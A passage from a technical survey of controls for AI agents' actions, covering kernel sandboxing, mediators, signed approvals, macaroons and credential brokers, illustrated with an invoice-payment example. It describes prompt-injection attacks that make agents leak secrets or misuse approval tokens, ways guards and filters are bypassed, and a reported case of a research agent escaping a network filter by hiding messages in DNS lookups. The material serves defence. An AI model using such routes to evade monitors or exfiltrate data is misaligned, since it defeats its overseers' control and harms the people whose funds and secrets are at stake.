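- Claude Code's command for stopping a task reported success while the process kept running.

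With only five repeats, a result of five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, according to the paper. This matters little for judging whether a route is closed, since a single success proves that it is open.

### When the checked route carries the wrong content

Closing every alternate path guarantees that a check always runs, but the check may still examine too little. Singh and Srinivasa studied this problem in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), using an agent that did small jobs in a code repository. Some jobs required the agent to upload a status report to an approved service. The attacker controlled only text that the agent would read, and tried to make the agent disclose a planted secret or change a protected file.

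The researchers combined three controls: a guard that examined each proposed tool call, a sandbox that removed the agent's network access and made protected files read-only, and a mediator outside the sandbox that sent the requests the guard had approved. They judged each run by the files and messages it produced, because the controls' logs could record a block even when the secret had leaked by another route. They did a pilot of 110 runs and a larger set of 300.

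| Controls | Harmful attack runs, pilot | Ordinary tasks completed, pilot | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Ordinary tasks completed, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a search for secrets | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

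With the sandbox alone, the researchers observed no harm. The closed network route kept the secret from leaking and the write restrictions kept the protected files unchanged, but every legitimate upload also failed. Adding the mediator made uploads work again, but it also let the secret leak. Its requests had all passed a check, but only of their destination, and the attacker had asked the agent to send the secret to the approved service. Adding a search for complete lines from secret files stopped the leaks in the pilot. In the larger set, one attack got past the search in both of its runs by sending the secret without the rest of its line.

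A follow-up of 80 runs used two existing products, the SafeAgents guard and the OpenShell sandbox. A fault in the guard's AI judge made 12 runs unusable. In the remaining attack runs, harm occurred in 4 of 8 with the guard alone, in none of 12 with the sandbox alone, and in 2 of 7 with both plus a mediator. The guard missed a write to a protected file because it checked the name in the request, and the agent had used another name for the file. The sandbox stopped the write because the kernel checked which file the name led to.

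Singh and Srinivasa then had the mediator pass only a fixed public message. This blocked both attack runs, but also both legitimate uploads, because the agent had written a line break in a different notation. A version that tolerated such differences delivered both legitimate uploads and blocked both attacks. The study used one small local model and tasks that the researchers wrote themselves, and the last test had only four runs, so it isn't evidence of how often such failures occur elsewhere. It does show that a route belongs in *M* only if the check examines everything the policy depends on. The company therefore needs a rule about the payee and the amount, not just one that permits connections to the bank.

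### Leaving a tool process one destination

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six agent frameworks and found that none fully guarantees that pausing, cancelling or timing out a run stops its actions. Five of the six can ask a person for approval before an action, and in all five, another action from the same step could take effect while the person was still deciding.

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small program that runs separately from the framework. Before a tool takes any action with an outside effect, it submits the action to SoundGate and waits for a release. SoundGate holds actions that need approval until a person decides, and refuses those the person rejects. It also refuses to release the same action twice or to release anything from a cancelled run.

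These guarantees depend on what Khan calls a complete-mediation contract, which requires every operation with an outside effect to wait for a release for that particular action. This is the condition *P(e)* ⊆ *M* applied to SoundGate. Khan proved the four properties for a mathematical model of the program's core, then ran the model and the real program side by side through 12 million random operations and found no difference. However, the proofs assume the contract holds, so whoever deploys SoundGate has to establish that by other means.

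One way to close alternate paths is to put a wrapper around every tool. If a developer forgets to wrap one, it runs without a check, and nobody notices. A scan of the source code can find many unwrapped direct calls, but it misses calls that the code builds at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries.

Khan therefore also has the Linux kernel enforce the contract for network traffic, in either of two ways:

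- A network namespace gives a group of processes its own separate view of the network. Khan's version contains only the machine's internal loopback connection, with SoundGate at the other end. Any attempt to connect elsewhere fails because no route exists.
- eBPF lets an administrator load small programs that the kernel runs at chosen points. Khan attaches four of them to the group of processes that contains the tool. Whenever a process in the group tries to open a connection or send a packet, over either version of the internet protocol, the kernel refuses unless the destination is SoundGate.

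With either rule, a forgotten wrapper causes an error the first time the tool runs, so the developer finds out. Khan repeated his tests of the five Python frameworks inside loopback-only namespaces, and the repair worked in all of them. But a tool that is allowed to connect only to SoundGate can't reach the bank even after a release, so in the payment example SoundGate, or a component behind it, would have to send the request.

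Network rules leave channels inside the machine open. A tool could write a payment order into a folder that another program processes every night, or pass it to that program through a local socket or shared memory. Khan closes these channels with seccomp, a kernel feature that filters the system calls a process may make. A test program that had used all three channels could use none of them once the filter was on. Since this filter blocks all file writing, he adds Landlock, which restricts a process to particular directories, for tools that need to save their work. In his test, the tool could write only to its working folder. On a customer-service benchmark, SoundGate added about one millisecond per write and refused no legitimate action.

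Each kernel feature can express only certain rules. *Sandlock* (2026), a sandbox for agent code, uses Landlock for fixed rules about files, network ports and communication between processes, and seccomp for system calls it always forbids. When a decision depends on circumstances, such as which program the agent is about to start, the kernel pauses the call while a supervising process decides.

*ContractWarden* (2026) points out that none of these features directly expresses a rule like "after reading this file, the process may not use the network". It attaches eBPF programs to the kernel's security hooks, where they can record earlier events and deny an operation before it happens. *ActPlane* (2026) also enforces such rules. On 361 safety tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it. It increased running time by 1.9% to 8.4%. This substantially reduces accidents,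 but the remaining 26% may include routes that an attacker could choose.

The kernel also has little information about what an action means. It can detect that a process is connecting to the bank, but if the process encrypts its own traffic, as most do, a rule on connections can't distinguish a $420 payment from one for $9,800. Toyoda and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which kernel enforcement covers the most paths, while a gateway covers few but can read the full request. SoundGate combines the two, using kernel rules to close alternate paths and a separate program to check requests.

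### When the attacker controls the kernel

All of these kernel rules work only if the attacker can't change them. Khan excludes tools that gain administrator rights or exploit the kernel, and Son notes that a kernel exploit would compromise his checker directly. An attacker with administrator rights on the host can unload an eBPF program or start a new process outside the restricted group without using an exploit.

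Closure therefore depends on the attacker. For an attacker *A*, let *P*ₐ*(e)* be the routes that *A* can use and *M*ₐ the routes with a check that *A* can't alter or switch off. The condition becomes

*P*ₐ*(e)* ⊆ *M*ₐ

When a text attacker becomes a host attacker, *P*ₐ*(e)* grows because the attacker can now use every account, file and login session on the machine. *M*ₐ loses every check that runs on the host, including SoundGate if the company installed it there. Moving SoundGate to another machine protects the program itself, but the rules that forced tools to use it were in the host's kernel and no longer work.

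The company can enforce the network rule outside the host, for example with a firewall on separate equipment that lets the host connect only to the machine running SoundGate. This blocks the host's direct connections to the bank. The attacker may still be able to use the build job or the second agent if the firewall permits the connections the agent needs for its ordinary work. A bank key left on the host also remains at risk.

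The other option is to keep the credentials off the host. Kodathala ranks this above a scan for tools that overlap with the gateway and above a network lock. The definition of closure helps explain why. Closing routes by rule requires a complete list of routes, and nobody can be sure of having one. The bank, however, can list every key and login that can authorize a payment, because it issued or registered them. If none of these is on the host, every direct route to the bank fails, including routes nobody thought of.

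| Route | What has to hold against a host attacker |
|---|---|
| Payment tool | A component outside the host has the key and checks each request itself, or the bank does the checking |
| Shell | No account on the host has a copy of the key |
| Browser session | No browser profile on the host has a bank login, including profiles that belong to employees |
| Build job | The repository service requires approval from someone whose login is not on the host |
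| Second agent | It runs on another machine, where a check applies the payment policy whatever the first agent claims |

The last two routes stay open even after the company removes every bank credential from the host, because the build service and the second agent have their own credentials and the host can send them requests. Each credential holder that accepts requests from the host therefore needs its own check.

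*ZeroGate* acknowledges the same limit in its prototype, which can't stop a hostile program that has obtained the privileged token. It proposes either letting only a trusted component that the agent can't bypass hold the credential, or having the receiving service verify each request.

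## Services that verify each request themselves

All five routes to the payment end at the bank, as would any route the company failed to list. If the bank itself refuses every unauthorized payment, the route a request took doesn't matter. This requires the bank to apply the same test to its website, its payment interface and any other way of instructing it.

A trusted sink is a service that carries out an action only after verifying for itself, without relying on the host, that the request is authorized. The term has no settled definition. Microsoft's "privileged sink" is a function inside the agent's process, and Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues use "sink" for a point inside their checker that every send or write has to pass. An attacker who compromises the host controls both, so neither is a trusted sink in this sense. A bank that pays on a valid API key alone isn't one either, because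 the key proves only that the sender has it.

### The acceptance rule

To authorize a payment without trusting the host, the bank needs evidence that the host can't produce. A digital signature can provide it. The approver keeps a private key somewhere other than the host, and the bank has the matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't make them. The approver might be an employee who confirms payments on a phone, or an accounting system that compares invoices with orders. The $420 invoice then goes as follows:

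1. The approver's system records the operation, its arguments (the payee and the amount), the requester (the company), an expiry time and a nonce, which is a random number that no other approval uses.
2. It writes these fields in a canonical form, with one fixed order and notation, so that the same payment always produces the same bytes. Singh and Srinivasa's mediator blocked legitimate uploads for lack of such a form.
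3. It computes a digest of the result, a short fingerprint that changes if any field changes, and signs the digest.
4. The host sends the payment request to the bank with the signature attached.
5. The bank computes the digest again from the request it is about to carry out, and ignores any digest that the host supplies.

With H for the digest function, *pk* for the approver's public key, σ for the signature and *U* for the bank's list of used nonces, the rule is:

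*d* = H(operation, arguments, requester, nonce, expiry)

accept only if Verify(*pk*, *d*, σ) succeeds, the current time is before the expiry, and the nonce is not in *U*

The bank accepts a request and adds its nonce to *U* in one indivisible step. Otherwise, an attacker could send two copies at once, and both could pass the test before the bank records either.

| What a host attacker tries | Field that stops it | Why the bank refuses |
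|---|---|---|
| Replace the supplier with the attacker's account | Arguments | The payee is part of the digest, so the signature no longer matches |
| Raise $420 to $9,800 | Arguments | The amount is part of the digest too |
| Send the approved payment twice | Nonce | The bank finds the nonce in *U* |
| Put a new nonce on the old approval | Nonce | The approver signed the old nonce |
| Save the approval and use it next month | Expiry | The time has passed, and a later date would break the signature |
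| Turn the payment into a standing order | Operation | The approver signed a single payment |
| Charge the payment to another company | Requester | The approver signed for this company |

The attacker can still drop the payment or delay it until the approval expires. The rule also doesn't restrict how many payments the company makes in a day, so either the approver or the bank has to keep a count to enforce the limit of 20.

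*Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a specification for admitting or refusing agent actions, prescribes the same sequence of canonical form, digest and signature for its permission tokens. It requires an expiry time, but warns that its nonce doesn't prevent repeats unless the service also remembers which nonces it has seen. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested single-use tokens by presenting each one a second time immediately, and the checker rejected all 452. The test ran in one process, whereas a bank with many servers would need them all to share one list of used tokens. An attacker who restored the agent host to an earlier state wouldn't erase that list, because it is kept at the bank.

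The rule fails if the host has the signing key. In *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026), the service checks nearly everything it should: the caller's identity, the target, a digest of the request body, the signature, the nonce and the time. But the caller signs the request, so if the caller is the agent, an attacker who controls the host can sign a $9,800 payment to their own account and pass every check. The signature then shows which host sent the request and that nobody altered it in transit, but not that anyone approved it.

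A key shared among several parties causes a similar problem. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, simulated a healthcare reimbursement process in which four parties passed requests along. The evidence of each request's permissions relied on a shared secret, so anyone who had it could change the permissions and produce valid evidence for the changed version. With a public and private key pair, the parties that verify an approval can't create one.

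### What a stolen token is worth

Few services require a signature over the exact request. Most accept credentials that grant broader authority, and what an attacker on the host gains by stealing one varies widely.

| Form of authority | What the service checks | What a host attacker gains by stealing it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped API key | The key is valid and its scope includes payments | Any payment within the scope, from any machine, until someone revokes the key |
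| Short-lived token | The same, and the token has not expired | The same payments until it expires, plus new tokens for as long as the host can obtain them |
| Key-bound token | A fresh signature from the client's own key | Nothing from the token alone, but any payment it allows if the attacker can also use the key |
| Macaroon with added restrictions | Nobody has removed a restriction, and the request meets them all | Whatever the least restricted copy on the host allows |
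| Server-side single-use capability | Its own records contain an unused capability for this exact request | At most the one effect that someone had already approved |

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) is the main standard for key-bound tokens. The client creates a key pair, and the server that issues the token ties it to the public key. With every request, the client sends a new proof, which is a signature over the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a digest of the token. Someone who steals only the token can't make these proofs.

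The proof doesn't cover the body of the request. Fett and colleagues left it out to avoid converting web messages to a canonical form, though the standard allows extensions. In the payment example, the payee and the amount are usually in the body. A proof that the tool code made for the $420 payment would therefore also match a request to pay $9,800 sent to the same URL.

DPoP also does little against an attacker who is still on the host. The attacker can copy a private key stored in an ordinary file along with the token, and can use a key that can't leave its storage to sign proofs on the spot. Fett and colleagues put the equivalent case in a web browser, where malicious code runs within the client application, outside the standard's scope because they see no feasible defence at that level. Such code could also prepare proofs with future dates and send them elsewhere for later use, but the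 server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a value it has just chosen. DPoP helps mainly when a token leaks or after the company has removed the intruder. Stolen GitHub tokens that still worked a day after the Nx attack would have been useless if GitHub had bound them to keys that the malware couldn't copy.

#### Macaroons

A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, but from which nobody can remove them. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret and a piece of text into a short code. Without the secret, nobody can compute the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the secret. Each code serves as the secret for the next one. For the payment, an issuer and later holders might build this chain:

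*s*₀ = HMAC(root secret, "request 123")

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "payments only")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "payee is Supplier A")

*s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, "amount is $420")

The token contains the four texts and only the last code, *s*₃. Whoever has the root secret can recompute the chain and compare the result with *s*₃. An attacker would need *s*₂ to remove the limit on the amount, and the token doesn't contain it. The chain alone doesn't make the token single-use, so the verifier still has to record the request number.

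*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses macaroons in systems where several agents pass tasks to one another. The user sends a request in plain language to a central identity service, which selects permissions that seem relevant, up to a fixed number, and puts them in a new macaroon. Each agent adds restrictions before passing on a copy. Before a service acts, it queries the identity service, which recomputes the chain, checks that every agent and the user may perform the action, and has a language model judge whether the action fits the original request.

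Adding a restriction took about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 for exchanging the token at a central server. This difference matters little while language models are slow, because a complete request took 10.8 seconds on average and the models accounted for about 10 of those. Choosing the initial permissions is harder. When it could grant at most 10 of 1,217 permissions, the identity service found every permission a task needed in 90.9% of cases. However, 75.6% of the permissions it granted were unnecessary, and anyone who stole the token would get those too.

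Veski and colleagues assume that the agents' code is honest and that only the models' reasoning may go wrong. This assumption fails when an attacker controls the host. An agent that gives another agent a restricted copy of its macaroon keeps its own broader version, which an attacker on its host can use instead. The restriction to $420 helps only if someone adds it before the macaroon reaches the host. A dishonest agent could also claim to be a more privileged one. Veski and colleagues suggest either having a separate proxy record the agents' identities or having each agent sign its own entry. In their implementation of signed entries, tokens grew to nearly 2 megabytes after 25 handovers.

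#### Server-side capabilities

Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, keep a record of each approved action on the server. The token that the agent presents is worthless without a matching entry there, so even a forged signature would not be enough. The user first reviews and signs a list of permitted effects on a trusted screen. A proposed request then has to pass three checkpoints:

- H1 ties the request to one transaction in the server's records, after checking that it matches the user's list.
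- H2 uses up any confirmation that the policy requires, reserves one unit of the permitted quota and issues one capability.
- H3 changes the capability from "issued" to "claimed" in a single database operation, so only one of two simultaneous attempts can succeed.

Each checkpoint also rechecks whether the permission still stands, since the user may have revoked it. Just before sending the request, the system loads its own stored copy of it and discards any changes the agent has made since. In the prototype, a trusted adapter in front of the service does this work and holds the service's credential. Tong and colleagues also allow for services that perform equivalent checks themselves.

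In the strongest test of AID-Guard, the attacker controlled the agent completely and submitted 44 harmful action sequences directly. All 44 succeeded without AID-Guard and none succeeded with it, while all 44 matching legitimate requests went through. In another test, Qwen3 Max was told to carry out the attacks. A defence that only marks untrusted text for the model stopped 15 of 44, and AID-Guard stopped all 44. These results show that the checks work even when the agent doesn't cooperate. They don't cover an attacker who controls the host, because the prototype ran on a trusted Windows machine and the paper excludes compromised trusted hosts. To resist such an attacker, the company would have to put the adapter and its records on another machine or at the service.

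Exact approvals made the agents less useful. Of 48 ordinary tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 without AID-Guard and 20 with it, and Qwen3 Max completed 42 and 25. In most of the failures AID-Guard caused, the agent had used a permitted function with arguments that differed from the approved ones. A looser version, which allowed any arguments of the right type and up to three uses, completed more tasks and still blocked every attack in the tests. The median request time rose from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds in the unoptimized prototype. Exact approvals probably suit invoice payments better than open-ended work, because the payee and amount are known before the agent starts.

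AID-Guard also deals with a repeat that a nonce can't prevent. Suppose the bank pays the supplier but its confirmation never arrives, perhaps because an attacker on the host hid it. If the company assumes that the payment failed and approves it again, the second approval has a new nonce, and the bank pays twice. AID-Guard issues a replacement only once the service has confirmed that the original request had no effect and can no longer take effect. If the service can't confirm this, AID-Guard leaves the request unresolved. Tong and colleagues tested this rule in 40 schedules with the payment service Stripe (in test mode) and the email service Resend, and found no duplicates.

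### Approvals that the service doesn't compare with the request

A service that requires an approval token is not necessarily a trusted sink. Shi and Mou (2026), in *When Approval Becomes Execution*, studied this in a security competition with simulated company services. The attacker wrote a task that looked like routine office work but required a protected document. When the document service refused the agent's request, the agent obtained a token from an approval service and tried again, and the document service released the document.

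In nine repeats of the original attack, the agent obtained and used a token every time, and it completed the exact operation in eight. Shi and Mou then removed one element of the attack at a time, such as the instructions on how to get approval. The attack still succeeded in all 12 runs, so the wording of the task probably mattered less than how the services behaved. Two tests outside the document services didn't reproduce the pattern, so the evidence is limited to one set of simulated services. Shi and Mou didn't test any fixes.

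The document service apparently treated possession of a token as sufficient. Shi and Mou list six things it should have compared with the request: who is asking, who approved, which document, what action, where the document will go, and for what purpose. Their list adds the approver to the fields in the acceptance rule. In the payment example, a valid signature from an employee who isn't allowed to approve payments should fail. The approval service also contributed to the failure by issuing a token in an approver's name without any visible check that the approver had authority over the document. A stricter document service wouldn't have helped if the approval service had issued a token that exactly matched the request to anyone who asked.

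### Where the service's control ends

Even a correct check at the service may come too early. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, calls the last point at which anyone can still prevent an effect its "effect frontier". If something relevant changes between the check and the effect frontier, the service may carry out an action that nobody approved. Santos-Grueiro found six such cases in four widely used systems, and each system behaved as its provider had documented.

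On GitHub, someone can add new code to a proposed change after a reviewer approves it but before an agent asks GitHub to merge it. GitHub's own interface lets the caller name the exact version the reviewer saw, and refuses the merge if that version has changed. GitHub's official tool for agents lacks this option. In 25 paired trials of GitHub's interface, GitHub merged the changed code every time the caller omitted the version. When the caller named the version, GitHub blocked every merge with changed code and allowed every merge with unchanged code. In one run, the official agent tool also merged the changed code.

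A payment approval can have the same weakness if it names "Supplier A" and the host or the bank looks up the account number later. An attacker who has changed the account number in the address book receives the money, even though the name and amount match the approval. The approver therefore has to sign an approval that includes the account number.

Santos-Grueiro also traced one protective control in each of 20 operations from the service's interface, through the programming library, to the agent's tool. The libraries kept all 20 controls. The agent tools kept 11, omitted two, weakened two and moved five to a different decision point. An agent's tool description may therefore show fewer protections than the service offers, so a developer should read the service's interface documentation before concluding that the service can't check something.

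Revoking access can also take effect too late. In Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs, Santos-Grueiro paused a request after the permission check and then withdrew the permission. Once every server had applied the change, he released the request, and it still wrote its message. Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, let an already admitted request through in all 30 trials of a similar test. His fix for Kafka reports the withdrawal as complete only when all earlier requests have finished. It stopped the late messages but reduced throughput by 15% to 19% in his test setup.

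A company that discovers an intruder and cancels the agent's authority can't assume that payments have stopped, because requests the bank has already accepted may still be in a queue. Even an accurate confirmation from the bank that it has cancelled the authority covers only new requests, so the company also has to ask about payments in progress.

### Whether a trusted sink makes a sidecar unnecessary

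Many designs protect the API key by moving it to a sidecar, a separate process or container beside the agent that forwards approved requests. There is a good argument that a trusted sink makes this unnecessary. If the bank accepts only requests that an approver has signed in full, the host has nothing worth stealing. An attacker who steals the signed approval for $420 can use it only to pay that supplier that amount once, which the company wanted anyway. An attacker who controls the kernel can also take over a sidecar on the agent host, and a sidecar checks only the requests that go through it, whereas the bank checks every request it receives. The company already depends on the bank to handle its money correctly, so this design adds little to the trusted computing base apart from the approver.

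*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) supports part of this argument. In its experiments, text planted in web pages steered a browser agent into approving access that was never mentioned in its task. When the service compared each request with what was named in the user's task, none of 70 attacks succeeded, although the agent sent the harmful request every time. The service also completed the action in every control run where the action was named in the task. This required no change to the model. However, the attacks used only planted text and ran against a test server, and the service needed a reliable description of the task. If that description comes from the agent's host, an attacker who controls the host can rewrite it.

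The argument also assumes that the service can verify exact requests, and many can't. More than half of the MCP servers in the analysis that Ganesan cites relied on static keys or personal access tokens. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, point out that ordinary scopes define everything an application may ever do and can't express what the user wants at the moment. An agent given permission to export records for some tasks could also use it when the user has asked only for a summary. The company usually can't change the services it depends on. Veski and colleagues had to build a proxy for services that don't support macaroons. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) requires a remote gateway wherever a provider's interface can't keep the real credential away from the agent.

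A service with precise permissions still lacks information about the user's task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an email that passes every check on its format and arguments but contains customer data from a different task. Similarly, the bank can't detect that the $450 payment to a listed supplier isn't owed, because it doesn't have the company's invoices.

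Zhu and Wang try to supply the missing information with a short-lived certificate that a gateway derives from the user's own message. The certificate can only narrow the agent's existing permissions. In 306 trials with language models, no unsafe action ran to completion. The system still accepted requests that went beyond what the user had asked for in 9% to 27% of the relevant cases, depending on the setup, but all of these remained drafts and never ran. Zhu and Wang conclude that the main remaining difficulty is making the certificates precise enough.

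Whatever issues the approvals must be outside the host. In Kodathala's gateway, for instance, the signing keys and the policy are on a separate machine so that a compromised agent can't forge an approval. The issuer also needs its own source of facts, such as the company's order records, or a direct channel to the user. If it learns what to approve from the host alone, an attacker could report a false $9,800 invoice and receive a genuine signature.

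*AI Identity* (2026) describes an existing sign-in procedure that provides such a line. The agent asks an identity provider for access, the provider sends a prompt to a device the user registered earlier, and it issues a token only after the user agrees. For a payment, the prompt would have to show the payee's account and the amount, and the token would have to contain both. If the user agrees to a general request for "payment access", an attacker on the host can use the resulting token to pay anyone.

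## Sidecars and gateways that hold the credentials

If the bank accepts any request with a valid API key, the company can still move the key from the agent to a credential broker, a separate component that adds the key to the requests it allows. The broker has to check the requests itself because the bank checks only the key. A sidecar is a broker on the agent's own machine, and a gateway is one on a different machine.

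### A brokered payment, step by step

The agent's software needs something to put where the key normally goes. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, uses a placeholder, a string that is worthless outside the system. Tracekit Box runs each agent job in its own small virtual machine and keeps the real keys outside it. With a broker of this kind, the $420 payment goes as follows:

1. The pay tool builds its request as before, but attaches the placeholder in place of the key and sends the request to the broker.
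2. The broker authenticates the caller. It might check a certificate, or rely on a connection that only one virtual machine can use.
3. The broker compares the payee, the amount and the day's count with the policy. It keeps the count in its own records.
4. It replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request to the bank over its own encrypted connection.
5. The bank verifies the key, makes the payment and replies.
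6. The broker removes any copy of the key from the reply and passes the rest to the agent.

The broker's authentication in step 2 identifies the calling machine or process, but not who controls it. An attacker on the agent host can use the agent's certificate or connection, so only the policy in step 3 restricts what the attacker can request.

The broker must read a request to check it or replace the placeholder, but encryption normally prevents this. Ghosh's proxy, which acts as the broker, therefore creates a certificate authority for each virtual machine that the software inside trusts. This lets the proxy decrypt a request, change it and encrypt it again for the real service. The authority's certificates are valid only for services with an assigned secret, so the proxy can't use them to impersonate other sites.

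Brokers differ in how much they check. Ghosh's proxy sends a secret only to named hosts and only in one header, a labelled field at the start of a web request. A separate signing program allows or refuses each connection and records it, but neither component checks what the agent sends to an allowed host. If the company kept its bank key in Tracekit Box, an attacker inside the virtual machine could not read the key but could still pay a stranger $9,800, because that request also goes to the bank with the placeholder in the right header. To enforce the payment policy, the company needs a broker that can read the payee and the amount.

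Some brokers hand the agent a credential instead of inserting one. In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's AI Red Team advises developers to start a sandbox with few or no credentials and add only those the current task needs, ideally as short-lived tokens that a broker supplies on demand. The team lists this as a recommendation, whereas its mandatory controls restrict network access, writes outside the workspace and changes to the agent's configuration.

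An attacker on the host can copy such a token and, until it expires, send requests that bypass the broker. A broker that inserts the credential itself can check every request that uses it, so it is the better choice for the bank key.

### Replies that contain the key

Some services include parts of the request in their reply. A debugging page may list every header, or an error message may quote the rejected key. The broker has just put the real key into one of those headers, so an unfiltered reply would deliver it to the agent. An attacker can therefore get the key through a single page that echoes headers on an allowed host, without controlling the bank.

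Ghosh's proxy searches replies for the key, both in plain text and in several encoded forms, including hexadecimal and base64, and overwrites any copy it finds. It requests uncompressed replies from the services so that it can search them, and refuses partial replies and connections that switch to another protocol. It also blocks requests with the placeholder in the wrong place. In an end-to-end test, the receiving server got the real key in the correct header, while the virtual machine contained only the placeholder. When the test moved the placeholder to another header, the proxy refused the request.

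This filtering proved hard to get right. Ghosh tested 15 parts of the system by fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual or malformed inputs, and reports nine faults, all since fixed. Three of them affected the filtering of replies:

- The proxy didn't search a reply whose status code was below 100, so a service that echoed the key in such a reply could have revealed it.
- The text that replaced a key could combine with the characters around it to form the key again.
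- If one secret contained another and the reply arrived in pieces, parts of a secret could remain.

Even a correct filter recognizes only the encodings on its list, so a service that returned the key backwards, or one character at a time, could still reveal it. If the bank supported key-bound tokens, they would reduce this risk, because the broker's private key would never be in a header.

### Where the broker runs

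A broker protects the key only from attackers who can't reach the broker's memory and files. Where the broker runs largely determines which attackers those are.

| Location of the broker | What separates it from the agent | Who can take the credential |
|---|---|---|
| Same user account | Nothing reliable | A process attacker |
| Another container in the same pod | The kernel that both containers share | A host attacker with control of that kernel |
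| Outside the agent's virtual machine, on the same physical machine | The hypervisor | An attacker who breaks out of the virtual machine, or a platform attacker |
| A separate machine | The network | An attacker who breaks into that machine as well |

In all four locations, a text attacker can't read the key from the broker's storage unless the agent has a shell and the broker runs under the agent's user account.

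#### The same user account

A process attacker who shares the broker's user account can usually take the key and may also be able to send the broker commands. Tracekit Box's control interface, which runs outside the virtual machine, accepts commands from any process of the user who started it. Ghosh warns that a program managing the agents could therefore approve its own connections if it can run shell commands as that user, and advises running such a program under a different account.

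Each time the proxy uses a secret, the signing program records the secret's name and the destination. The agent can't reach the signing program from inside the virtual machine. But in all the runs Ghosh reports, the program shared a user account with the rest of the system, so another process running under that account could have forged records.

#### A sidecar in the same pod

Kubernetes groups containers into pods. The containers in a pod run on the same machine and can reach each other at a local network address. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) uses a pod to separate agents from their credentials in a design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. The agent runs in one container, and a sidecar in another holds the keys for the model provider, GitHub and other services. The agent sends its requests to the sidecar, which adds the right key. The sidecar also limits the rate,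 size and destinations of requests.

An audit of the company's agents showed why it wanted this design. One agent had 12 API keys in its shell startup file, and every user on the machine could read the agent's main configuration file, which contained all its stored credentials. With the sidecar, a process attacker in the agent's container would find no keys to copy, but could still send requests through the sidecar.

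An attacker who controls the host can read every key in the memory of a sidecar that shares the agent's kernel. Storing the keys in a Kubernetes secret and restricting who may read it doesn't prevent this, because the sidecar needs the usable key in memory when it sends a request.

Maiti's design uses gVisor to make it harder for an attacker in the agent's container to take control of the machine's kernel. gVisor handles the container's system calls itself, which keeps most of them from reaching the kernel. NVIDIA's team considers gVisor better than sharing a kernel directly, but says it may offer weaker guarantees than full virtualization. In Kubernetes, gVisor also normally encloses a whole pod, so an attacker who took over gVisor from the agent's container could probably reach the sidecar without breaking into the machine's kernel.

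Maiti claims that the sidecar eliminates the whole class of exposed credentials that the audit found, but reports no test of it. The audit covered an earlier group of virtual machines, where agents still kept credentials in files, and Maiti describes the sidecar as part of the system to which the company was migrating. The company fixed the four most serious findings on the day of the audit by removing keys from startup files and tightening file permissions. The audit is good evidence that credentials end up scattered across agent machines, but not that the sidecar prevents this.

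#### Outside the agent's virtual machine

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker can control everything inside it without controlling the machine underneath. Ghosh assumes this kind of attacker. Since the virtual machine is the agent host here, Tracekit Box is designed to keep its keys secret from an attacker who controls the host, even though the broker runs on the same physical machine.

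The location also helps to close other paths. The virtual machine has no network card and can communicate only through a few channels that the outer machine provides, so even an administrator inside it can't connect directly to the bank. The outer machine also looks up all internet names. Ghosh cites a September 2026 case in which an OpenAI research agent got past a network filter by hiding messages in such lookups and reached an outside chatbot.

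Tracekit Box passed all 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks on real virtual machines, including the two tests of the placeholder and a check that the virtual machine had no outside network connection. These were scripted checks of individual functions, and Ghosh hasn't yet tested the system with a capable agent that is trying to escape. Tracekit Box also runs without the "jailer" supplied with its virtual machine software to restrict an attacker who breaks out.

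The outer machine has to stay free of malware. The Shai-Hulud code in Tensorlake's development kit ran on the developer's workstation, outside the environment that isolates the agents. If a developer installed such a package under the account that runs Tracekit Box, the attacker's code would run outside the isolated environment, where the keys are held.

*Kairos* also monitors a virtual machine from outside, but leaves the agent's credentials inside. It looks for secrets in outgoing data by matching text, so it can miss a key that the agent has encoded. Against an agent that does this, *Kairos* guarantees only that every request goes through the monitor, not that the monitor decides correctly. A broker outside the virtual machine avoids this problem for the keys it holds, because the agent doesn't have them.

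*Kairos* can also hold a request, such as a payment, give the agent a stand-in reply, and decide whether to allow the request after seeing what the agent does next. With GPT-4.1 as the agent on the AgentDojo benchmark, this reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without a defence. When the monitor refused every uncertain action immediately, the agent completed only 42.7%, with about the same attack success. AgentDojo simulates its tools, so these results were measured through an adapter rather than at the virtual machine's boundary. In separate measurements at the boundary, the monitor added about 1.2 milliseconds per network request.

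#### A separate machine

A gateway on another machine has its own kernel and memory, so an attacker who controls the agent's host can send it requests but can't read the key unless the gateway has a flaw or the attacker finds a login for it. The company therefore has to keep the gateway's administrator credentials off the agent's host too.

Running the gateway in a separate virtual machine may not protect it from a platform attacker. If the agent and the gateway are both virtual machines at the same cloud provider, a dishonest operator could control the hypervisors under both. An attacker who has taken over only the physical machine beneath the agent gains no control over the gateway, unless the provider runs the gateway on that machine too.

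### When the agent doesn't use the gateway

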